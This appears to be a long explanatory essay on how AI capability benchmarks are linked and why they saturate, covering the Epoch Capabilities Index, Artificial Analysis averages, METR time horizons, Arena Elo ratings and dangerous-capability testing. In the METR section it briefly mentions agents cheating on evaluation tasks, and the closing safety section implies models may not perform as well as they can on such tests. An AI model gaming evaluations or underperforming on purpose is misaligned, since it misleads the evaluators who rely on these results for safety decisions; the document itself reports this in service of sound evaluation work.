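Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test and a new model only a hard one. Giving each model the other's test would not help much, because the old model would score about 2% on the hard test and the new one about 99% on the easy test. But a third model, released between the two, has taken both tests.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not taken | 0 |
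| Middle model | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New model | not taken | 73% | 5 |

If each test consists of equally difficult items with a discrimination of 1, a score of P puts a model ln(P/(1−P)) units above the test's difficulty. The last column then follows in three steps:

1. The zero point is arbitrary, so let the easy test have difficulty 0. The old model's 50% gives it an ability of 0, and the middle model's 88% gives it an ability of about 2.
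2. The middle model scores 12% on the hard test, which puts it two units below that test's difficulty. The hard test therefore has difficulty 4.
3. The new model scores 73% on the hard test, one unit above its difficulty, so its ability is 5.

The five-unit gap between the old and new models depends on four scores, each of which adds some error. With 500 items per test, the standard error of the gap is about 0.24 units. Comparing the two models directly on the easy test would raise it to 0.56. The direct comparison would also be very sensitive to faulty items. If 1% of the easy items were unanswerable, the new model's estimated ability would drop from 5 to about 4.1.

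The weak point is the middle model. If it had seen some of the easy test's questions in training and scored 95% instead of 88%, its estimated ability would rise to 2.9, the hard test's difficulty to 4.9 and the new model's ability to 5.9, although nothing about the new model or the hard test had changed. Real scales use many bridging models so that such distortions partly cancel out. They need at least two anyway, because tests also differ in how steeply scores rise with ability, and that slope can't be estimated from a single model's scores.

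### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, usually shortened to ECI, applies this idea to dozens of benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They model a score as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter curve from item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. The original version covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing 1,324 known scores, without using any information about release dates or computing power. The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

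Benchmark scores alone do not determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving the slopes. The scale's designers therefore have to choose values for two points, as Celsius did for the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, on a scale with no maximum. Because these two values are chosen, they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them.

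The slope determines how soon a benchmark saturates. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore much better at separating models near 145. WeirdML is more useful at the top of the scale, where the formula gives models at 162 and 166 expected scores of about 79% and 84% on WeirdML, compared with 97% and 99% on ARC-AGI.

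### Gaps between the leading models

On September 1, 2026, the top four models were within 1.4 points of one another. The table also includes Moonshot's Kimi K3 for comparison. The values and intervals come from Epoch AI.

| | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
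| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |

If the errors are independent, two leading models need to be about five points apart for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3 is just large enough, but its leads over the other three are much too small. Lee later put Sol at 162, four points behind GPT-6 Astra, and that gap would not be significant either if the errors are the same size.

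Treating the errors as independent is probably too strict. The intervals widen with distance from the anchors, from 2.3 points for GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, to 6.4 for Fable 5. Some of that extra width presumably reflects uncertainty about how far the scale stretches beyond GPT-5, and an error there would move all the leading models up or down together. The gaps between these models may therefore be more certain than their individual scores, but we can't tell how much more from the published intervals, which cover one model at a time.

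The tie also isn't good evidence that the models are equal. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for Fable 5's lead over Sol runs from −2.9 to 5.7 points, so the two would pass an equivalence test only if it allowed a difference of nearly six points. Epoch AI estimates that the leading edge has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. A six-point margin is therefore lenient, since it equals about five months of progress.

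The index is much better at measuring larger distances. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used it to measure how outdated the models in academic studies are, covering papers from 2022 to 2026, a period in which many benchmarks were introduced and dropped. In 12,668 papers, the models tested were typically 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time. In the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place, the typical gap was 3.5 points, so some of the larger figure may come from guessing the dates.

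A high place on the scale does not mean that a model meets any particular standard. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on trials of these two and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six had met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### An average of a changing set of tests

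Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index more simply, by giving every model the same tests and taking a weighted average of the scores. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0, which has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. This approach avoids some of the Epoch index's problems, because it needs no assumption about how scores rise with ability, and differences in set-up are less of a worry when one firm runs all the tests.

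But an average gives a saturated test as much weight as before. Suppose an index has five equally weighted tests. Two models both score 98% on two of them, and one model leads by ten points on each of the other three. The index shows a gap of six points, and with more saturated tests the gap would shrink further. In the Epoch index, a benchmark that both models have nearly maxed out has little influence on their estimated capabilities, because its curve is flat there. Artificial Analysis has to remove such tests by hand, and it now lists 14 as legacy evaluations:

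| Field | Retired tests |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and science | MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode, CritPt |
| Mathematics | MATH-500, AIME 2025 |
| Coding and command-line tasks | LiveCodeBench, FrontierCode 1.1, Terminal-Bench Hard, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| Customer service | τ²-Bench Telecom, τ³-Banking |
| Long documents | AA-LCR |

Some of the tests dropped from the index still had plenty of room for higher scores. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), at 53%. Version 5 of the index replaces that test with HLE-Diamond and uses newer editions of CritPt, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench. Turnover is fast, and none of the three tests of AI agents that were in the index in June remains.

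A model's score can change when an index changes version, even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that scores 90% and 60% on an index's two tests has an average of 75%. If the first test is replaced with a harder one on which the model scores 40%, its average falls to 50%.

A similar problem makes Anthropic's recent models hard to compare. Vellum gives 65.7 for Fable 5.1 on version 4.1.1 of the index. In November, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reported 65 for its successor on a set of nine tests. The two scores come from different sets of tests, so their similarity doesn't show that Anthropic made no progress. The costs aren't comparable either. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at maximum effort, according to a September post from Artificial Analysis (2026), and Fable 5.2 cost $26.54. The newer model may write more, the newer tasks may be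 longer, or both.

Running the same models on both versions would help, since those models could serve the same purpose as the middle model in the example. Their paired scores give a rough conversion from old scores to new ones. But no single conversion works well if the new version tests a different mix of skills. The October change lowered scores unevenly, widening the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model.

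The Epoch index has no sharp breaks of this kind, but its past values drift. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, and warns that a model's value may change slightly as new results arrive, even if nobody has tested it again. GPT-5.6 Sol was at 161 in the September data and at 162 in Lee's later comparison. That change is well within the error, but it is larger than the 0.8-point gap between first and second place in September, so comparisons should use values from the same date.

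### Old models with few scores

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a linked scale to 4,605 scores from 782 models on 64 benchmarks to measure how fast the price of AI had fallen for a given level of quality. The scale was more precise for strong models than for weak ones, although Zhu had expected saturation to make it least precise at the top, where the best models get nearly everything right. The typical standard error fell from 0.187 in the weakest fifth of the models to 0.084 in the strongest fifth. It was 0.197 for models released in 2024 and 0.097 for those released in 2026.

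The main reason was the number of tests each model had taken. When Zhu took that number into account, the share of the variation in standard errors that he could explain rose from 13% to 69%. Developers and leaderboards test the latest models on everything and rarely go back to fill in the gaps for older or smaller ones. Epoch AI has said it also prioritizes leading models. On the Epoch index, the interval for LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, runs from 85.6 to 103.4, almost three times as wide as Fable 5's.

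The result is less reassuring about the top of the scale than it looks, because Zhu's model could hardly reveal saturation. The model converts each score s into ln(s/(1−s)) and assumes that the converted score has the same typical error, 0.449, on every benchmark and at every level. A score of 99% on a given benchmark therefore adds as much precision as a score of 50%. But on a 500-item benchmark, chance alone gives the converted score a standard error of about 0.45 at 99%, as much as the model allows for all sources of error together, compared with 0.09 at 50%.

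In Epoch AI's current method, the information a score provides is roughly proportional to P(1−P), where P is the expected score, so scores near 0% and 100% are less informative. The September intervals, which came from an earlier method, were narrowest in the middle of the range, though the choice of anchors partly explains this. Zhu's finding about thinly tested old models therefore looks solid, but the claim that precision is best at the frontier looks more like a product of the statistical model.

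Zhu also checked the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the scale. He could test nine for signs that they worked differently for models from different years, even at the same estimated ability, and six showed such signs. Contamination would produce this pattern, because later models have had more opportunity to see the questions, but other differences between models from different years could also explain it.

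Removing the six barely changed the order of the 496 models (rank correlation 0.998), but the distances between models were less stable. When Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, the price difference associated with a given capability difference fell by about half, and the estimated yearly fall in prices at constant quality shrank from 59% to 32%. Under the method he had chosen in advance, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance. Zhu concludes that agreement about rankings does not justify claims about how far apart models are. This matters for capability parity because the stated margin is a distance on such a scale.

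High correlations between scales also reveal little about the order of the top four models, as with the old and new ImageNet rankings. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the Epoch index and a measure built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. Zhu's scale and the Epoch index have a rank correlation of 0.93 across 504 models.

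### One dimension and incomplete data

The Epoch index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they chose the assumption for simplicity and argue that it works well enough. The single number accounted for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The strong general factor in most samples of models also suggests that one number works fairly well. But some of the prediction errors fit the "Claudiness" that Burnham found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

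Epoch AI has responded by publishing separate scales for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity scale needed 34 additional benchmarks because, according to *Domain-specific ECI*, the general ECI contains almost none on that subject. Two models with the same general ECI could therefore differ greatly at hacking.

Item response theory may also estimate question difficulty less precisely for AI models than for students. Schools use it with many students and comparatively few questions, while AI evaluators have perhaps a hundred models and thousands of questions. If 2,000 students answer an item with a discrimination of 1, the standard error of its difficulty can be as low as 0.045. With 100 models it is at least 0.2, even if all of them are close to the item's difficulty. If the item is informative for only 20 of them, the error is about 0.45. Models from the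 same developer also tend to share training data and make the same mistakes, so 100 models may provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones.

The Epoch index avoids most of this problem by using the average score on each benchmark. Its original version had to estimate two numbers for each of 38 benchmarks, rather than two for every question, of which MMLU alone has roughly 16,000. Ho and colleagues point out a drawback of using averages: splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit, even though the models had answered no additional questions.

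Averages can also hide disagreement at the level of individual questions. Zhu had individual answers for five benchmarks and fitted a two-parameter model to each. The resulting ability estimates had a typical rank correlation of 0.73 with his overall scale, but the correlation was only 0.10 for a set of chess puzzles.

The original Epoch data has 1,324 scores, which fill about a fifth of the table of 179 models by 38 benchmarks. The missing scores aren't random, because developers choose which results to announce. If a company publishes only the tests its model does well on, the scale will place the model too high. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk but says it also runs tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike.

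This reply works well for recent benchmarks but less well for old ones. Zhu took his scores from Epoch AI's own database and found that developers had supplied 40% of those on the ten linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others. Selective reporting could therefore distort the scale most where it joins old models to new ones. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index would understate how far those models trail closed ones.

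The index can avoid saturation only while somebody keeps supplying harder tests, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* advertised it in 2025 as "saturation-proof". In the example with three models, removing the hard test would leave the new model with only its 99% on the easy one, and no calculation could recover the lost information. Accordingly, Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common range, lie between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored 95% on every benchmark would not have one.

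When few models can do much on a new benchmark, its difficulty is hard to estimate precisely, because nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. If so, the first model to do well on one would look more capable than it is until enough others had caught up to correct the estimate.

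## Measures with no top score: long tasks, matches and user votes

A percentage score cannot exceed 100, and combined scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index delay that limit only as long as people keep writing harder tests. The length of the tasks a model can finish has no maximum, and neither does its rating from matches or user votes. All three measures can still stop separating the best models.

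### Small errors over many steps

Take a task with many steps in which one mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of finishing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times. That chance is 50% when

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps it has a 50% chance of finishing | Steps it has an 80% chance of finishing |
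|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Cutting a model's error rate per step to a tenth lets it complete tasks about ten times as long. On a test of 500 single steps, models with success rates of 99% and 99.9% would score less than a percentage point apart. That gap is 1.9 standard errors, which usually counts as a tie. On tasks of 100 steps, the same models would succeed 37% and 90% of the time.

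In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues conclude from this arithmetic that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Their experiment tested how well models carry out a plan when they don't have to devise it. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up at every turn, and asked for a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Among models that reason before they answer, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432.

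Long tasks magnify a difference between models, but if mistakes were independent, a test with a similar total number of single steps would detect the difference about as well. By a rough calculation, nine tasks of 100 steps each, or 900 steps in total, would have 80% power to distinguish the model that gets 99% of steps right from the one that gets 99.9% right. A test of single steps would need about 1,060 items to do the same.

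The main objection to the formula is that the steps aren't independent. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in their context. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason first largely did.

Agents can also notice a mistake and fix it. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten will get as far as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none, so two models with the same accuracy per step could differ tenfold in the length of task they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) attributes the growth in what agents can do mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A test of single steps captures little, if any, of a model's ability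 to adapt to mistakes.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues' paper introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluator estimates it:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.
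2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, P, from the length of the task, t.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

ln(P/(1−P)) = α − β log₂(t)

where α and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. Setting P to 50% gives a horizon of 2 to the power α/β. This is the two-parameter curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time standing in for an item's difficulty. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. The curve then gives it a 77% chance on a 30-minute task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour one.

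The hours refer to how long a task takes people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR times start each task without prior context, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had been random slips, six attempts at such a task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. GPT-5 was limited mostly by which tasks it could do, and the formula for compounding errors leaves that out.

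METR does not report a time horizon at 99% success. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

### A scale with no top still needs tasks that models fail

As with a perfect score on an ordinary test, the estimate becomes infinite if a model solves every task in the suite.

METR came close to that point in early 2026. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR had just enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

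Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calls the suite nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) adds that the suite has few long tasks and that their lengths are guessed more often than the lengths of shorter tasks. It has 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

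An interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the pace METR now reports. Two models could therefore be most of a year apart and still count as tied. In May 2026, METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The remedy is longer tasks, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that if 50 tasks of 32 hours each were added, having two people complete every task would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. By comparison, GPQA cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024.

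### The November 2026 update

METR built harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. At the new rate, a 27-hour horizon would pass 100 hours in about seven months, and timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 10,000 hours of work.

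The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is cost. Another is that a task's length can be measured only if an available expert can finish it, and the models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

The third difficulty is judgement, since some of the update's tasks have no answer that a program can check. These tasks bear on whether AI can take over AI research, the question behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring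 philosophical arguments.

Models are improving at this kind of work. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is evidently lower than being useful to METR's staff. But such a rating is much coarser than a measurement in hours, since two models could both be borderline and still differ a good deal. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

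Newsroom America also says OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier and more checkable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the difference. He compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models on METR's scale. He finds that the METR-scale estimates are 33 and 41 times as long.

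Those ratios are shaky because METR did not measure the horizons, which Naam converted from scores on the Epoch index. Among the criticisms he answers is that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. The direction of the gap is still believable, since it agrees with OpenAI's own account. A tie on METR's suite is therefore evidence about well-specified software tasks, and models with equal horizons there could perform differently on messier work.

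### Does twice as long mean twice as hard?

METR's chart spaces doublings of the time horizon equally, so a reader may suppose that each doubling represents the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this in October in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a single flexible curve for all the models, which can rise or stay level but not fall. They also used which models solved each task to estimate how hard it was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold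 increases.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve was better than the straight line at predicting results on held-out tasks, on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models the two methods give nearly the same results, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

The finding matters more for longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the present range. Where difficulty barely rises with task length, as between two and 30 minutes, two models with very different horizons have nearly the same ability. Where it rises steeply, two models with horizons of 40 and 50 hours could be far apart in ability. To claim parity on this scale, someone would need many long tasks to find out how steeply difficulty rises in the models' range.

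Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability, rescaled but not converted into hours, and almost exactly reproduced METR's published chart (R² = 0.996). METR's figures may be better read as a measure of ability on these tasks than as literal lengths of time.

The human timings are another weak point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those timings included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would move every model's horizon together, so it would affect a comparison of two models less than the claim that one of them can do 27 hours' work. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave the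 harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

Changing the task suite also changes the scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both the first version and version 1.1. A doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a 95% interval from just over 2 to 2.6. The sample is small, but the result suggests that joining old and new horizons into one trend line could mislead. METR has since changed the suite again.

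### Matches and Elo ratings

In a match the opponent supplies the difficulty, so the test gets harder as the competitors improve and nobody has to write new questions. The usual way to score matches comes from Arpad Elo, a physicist who devised a rating system for chess players. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected score of the higher-rated player is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

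with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. Without draws, this is the chance of winning.

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 40 | 55.7% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (result − expected score), where K is a constant that organisers choose. If K is 20, a player gains 12.8 points for beating someone rated 100 points higher and 7.2 for beating someone rated 100 points lower. The expected score follows the item response curve, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty.

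The Elo scale has no maximum, but the game being played may limit how high ratings can go. If a chess program draws 99 of 100 games against a perfect player and loses the other, the perfect player scores 50.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 3.5 Elo points. No player could get further ahead of that program.

The strongest chess programs are near this point. They draw nearly all their games with one another from balanced openings, so a long match may hardly separate them. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the best-known contest between such programs, therefore choose openings that favour one side. Each pair of programs plays every opening twice, swapping colours, so neither benefits from the advantage overall. The developers of Stockfish, one of the leading programs, also use unbalanced openings when they test whether a code change improves it.

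A good unbalanced opening is close to the border between a win and a draw, so a slightly stronger program wins more often with the better side and holds the draw more often with the worse one. If two programs play 100 games from balanced openings and one wins a single game, with 99 draws, that is no evidence of a difference. If they instead play 50 unbalanced openings twice each, one program might come out ahead on 16 and the other on four, with 30 level. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. The same two programs are now easier to tell apart because the organisers have replaced items that both get right with items of suitable difficulty.

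### The case that the leading models really are equal

Language models can also be compared in matches judged by users. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena fits ratings to all the votes together and reports them on a scale like Elo's.

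These ratings are the best evidence that the leading models have reached real parity. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index* reported that the gap between the first and tenth models had shrunk from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year, and the gap between the top two from 4.9% to 0.7%. The 2026 edition reported that the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in March 2026, and that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%.

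Most of the usual explanations for a tie apply poorly to Arena, because it has no fixed list of questions that could leak, no answer key that could contain mistakes and no highest possible score. Visitors submit their own prompts, which cover far more subjects than any exam.

The tie is also evidence that the two models are close. If two models meet in 10,000 votes and one wins 51% of them, the 90% interval for its true share runs from 50.2% to 51.8%, a lead of 1 to 13 rating points, so the models would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 25 points. People who use both models without seeing the brand names can hardly tell them apart, and an advocate of parity can fairly ask what a difference in general capability amounts to if it never shows in use.

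### What users can't see

The *AI Index* gives leads in Elo ratings as percentages, which are not meaningful because Elo ratings, like estimates of ability, have an arbitrary zero point. At ratings around 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the same lead would be 1.6%, but the predictions about who wins would not change.

The convergence remains when measured in points. Judging by ratings at the time of the 2025 edition, the first model's lead over the tenth fell from roughly 130 points to 70, and its chance of winning a vote against it fell from about 68% to 60%. Some of this narrowing may come from the list getting longer, because a developer can have several versions of one model near the top. The narrow gap between the best models of four different companies is harder to explain this way.

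A more serious difficulty is that many everyday prompts are too easy. When someone asks for a polite email or a recipe for lentils, any leading model can give a good answer, so the vote depends on taste. Suppose one prompt in ten is hard enough to show a difference, and the stronger model wins 90% of the votes on those and half of the rest. It would win 54% overall, a lead of 28 rating points, compared with about 380 on the hard prompts alone. Arena publishes a separate ranking for hard prompts, which helps, but people still type those prompts into a chat window and judge the answers within minutes.

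Voters can compare two answers for tone, length and layout, and they can spot an obvious mistake. But they also often can't tell which of two confident explanations of a blood test is right, and people tend to ask about things they don't know. As models come to know more than most of their users, voters miss a larger share of the differences between models. Costa describes what Arena measures as "perceived comparative usefulness", under a set of prompts that keeps changing.

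Developers can also influence the ratings directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on Arena and could choose which result to make public. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The paper also reported that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In one experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test with similar prompts. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer may test privately.

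Choosing the highest-rated of many versions raises a model's rating even if all the versions are equally good. If each rating has a standard error of five points, the best of 27 equal versions will be rated about ten points too high on average. New votes after release would remove that error, but not the advantage of a version that suits voters' tastes. An error of ten points matters little when comparing the first and fiftieth models, but it could change the order of four leaders within 25 points of one another. Selection can also make unequal models look equal if the weaker model's developer tries more versions.

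User votes still show that, on ordinary prompts, someone who switches from one leading model to another will seldom get an answer they like less. For most people, that is a good reason to choose by price or speed. The models are roughly equal in this sense, within a margin that can be stated. This parity does not extend to work that takes days or that the user cannot check, where METR's long tasks and the harder mathematics tests have separated models even when a chat would not.

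### A test that computes its own difficulty

Measures based on long tasks or user votes need people to time the tasks or judge the answers. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tries to avoid this by computing each question's difficulty from the question itself, before any person or leading model has solved it.

Each question gives the start of a sequence, which the model must continue. One example begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. The rule is to list Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy, so Albania comes next. Writing such a question is much easier than answering it, because the examiner starts from the rule. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easier than recovering them from the product.

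The difficulty comes from an idea of the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Imagine a solver that tries out possible rules, the most probable first, and spends more and more time on each. The effort it needs depends on how improbable the right rule is and how long the rule takes to run. Hernández-Orallo measures both with a small language model, called the reference machine:

difficulty in bits = −log₂(probability of the rule, given the visible terms) + log₂(number of tokens needed to run it)

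If the reference machine assigns the wording of the rule a probability of one in a million, the wording contributes about 20 bits. If running the rule takes 1,024 tokens, that adds 10 bits, for a total difficulty of about 30. Each additional bit doubles the search, so the unit means the same thing however strong models become. Item response theory, by contrast, cannot estimate a question's difficulty until some model has solved it.

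Many sequences have more than one sensible continuation, and the test has to exclude these sequences. The letters a, b, b, c, c could continue with another c, if each letter appears once more than the one before, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice. Hernández-Orallo accepts a question only if every rule that fits the visible terms and is about as simple as the best one gives the same next term. Showing more terms usually removes the ambiguity.

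He gave a first set of questions to 12 language models, which succeeded less often as the computed difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79). The reference machine had only 14 billion parameters, so a machine much weaker than the models being tested can still rank questions by difficulty. The hardest certified questions are about 190 bits beyond the ability of the strongest model in the trial, a version of OpenAI's Sol. This measured margin above the best model is much larger than any conventional benchmark has had.

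This headroom is useful only if the bits measure difficulty accurately. The formula calls for the simplest rule that produces the answer, but nobody can search every possible way of writing a rule, so the computed figure is an upper bound. A question may look very hard because the search missed a simple way to write the rule. The figure also depends on the choice of reference machine, since a rule that is complex for one model may be simple for another.

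Questions far beyond every model would produce a tie at zero, like the one on FrontierMath Erdős. But the method lets the examiner make new questions at any difficulty, including the level where the leading models succeed about half the time. If two models tied on several hundred of those, that would be good evidence that they are about equally able to find patterns in sequences.

It is much less certain that this skill reflects general capability. The models' abilities on the test correlated at 0.76 with their places on the Epoch index, but with 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

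## Saturated tests in decisions about safety

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before releasing them. Many of these tests are now saturated too, so developers have had to decide what a model may safely do when no test could show that its abilities are below a dangerous level.

### What a test can rule out

Developers mostly use these tests to rule out an ability. A model that can't do the simple parts of a job almost certainly can't do the whole job, but success on the simple parts doesn't show that it can do the rest.

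Suppose a model that can replace a human researcher would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a model that can't would pass 20% of the time. A failure is then strong evidence that a model lacks the ability, because it is 16 times as likely from a model that can't replace a researcher (80% against 5%). Now suppose models improve until even one that can't replace a researcher passes 90% of the time. A pass is then almost no evidence either way, because it is only 1.06 times as likely from a model with the dangerous ability. It also puts no upper limit on what the model can do.

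A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the dangerous work requires the skill tested, the test is sound, and the model had good tools and performed as well as it could.

### From research tasks to a staff survey

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, such a model needs stronger safeguards. The system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and safeguards, includes results on these research tasks:

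| Task | Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel (low-level code for AI chips) | 100× | 190×, or 427× with experimental software |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
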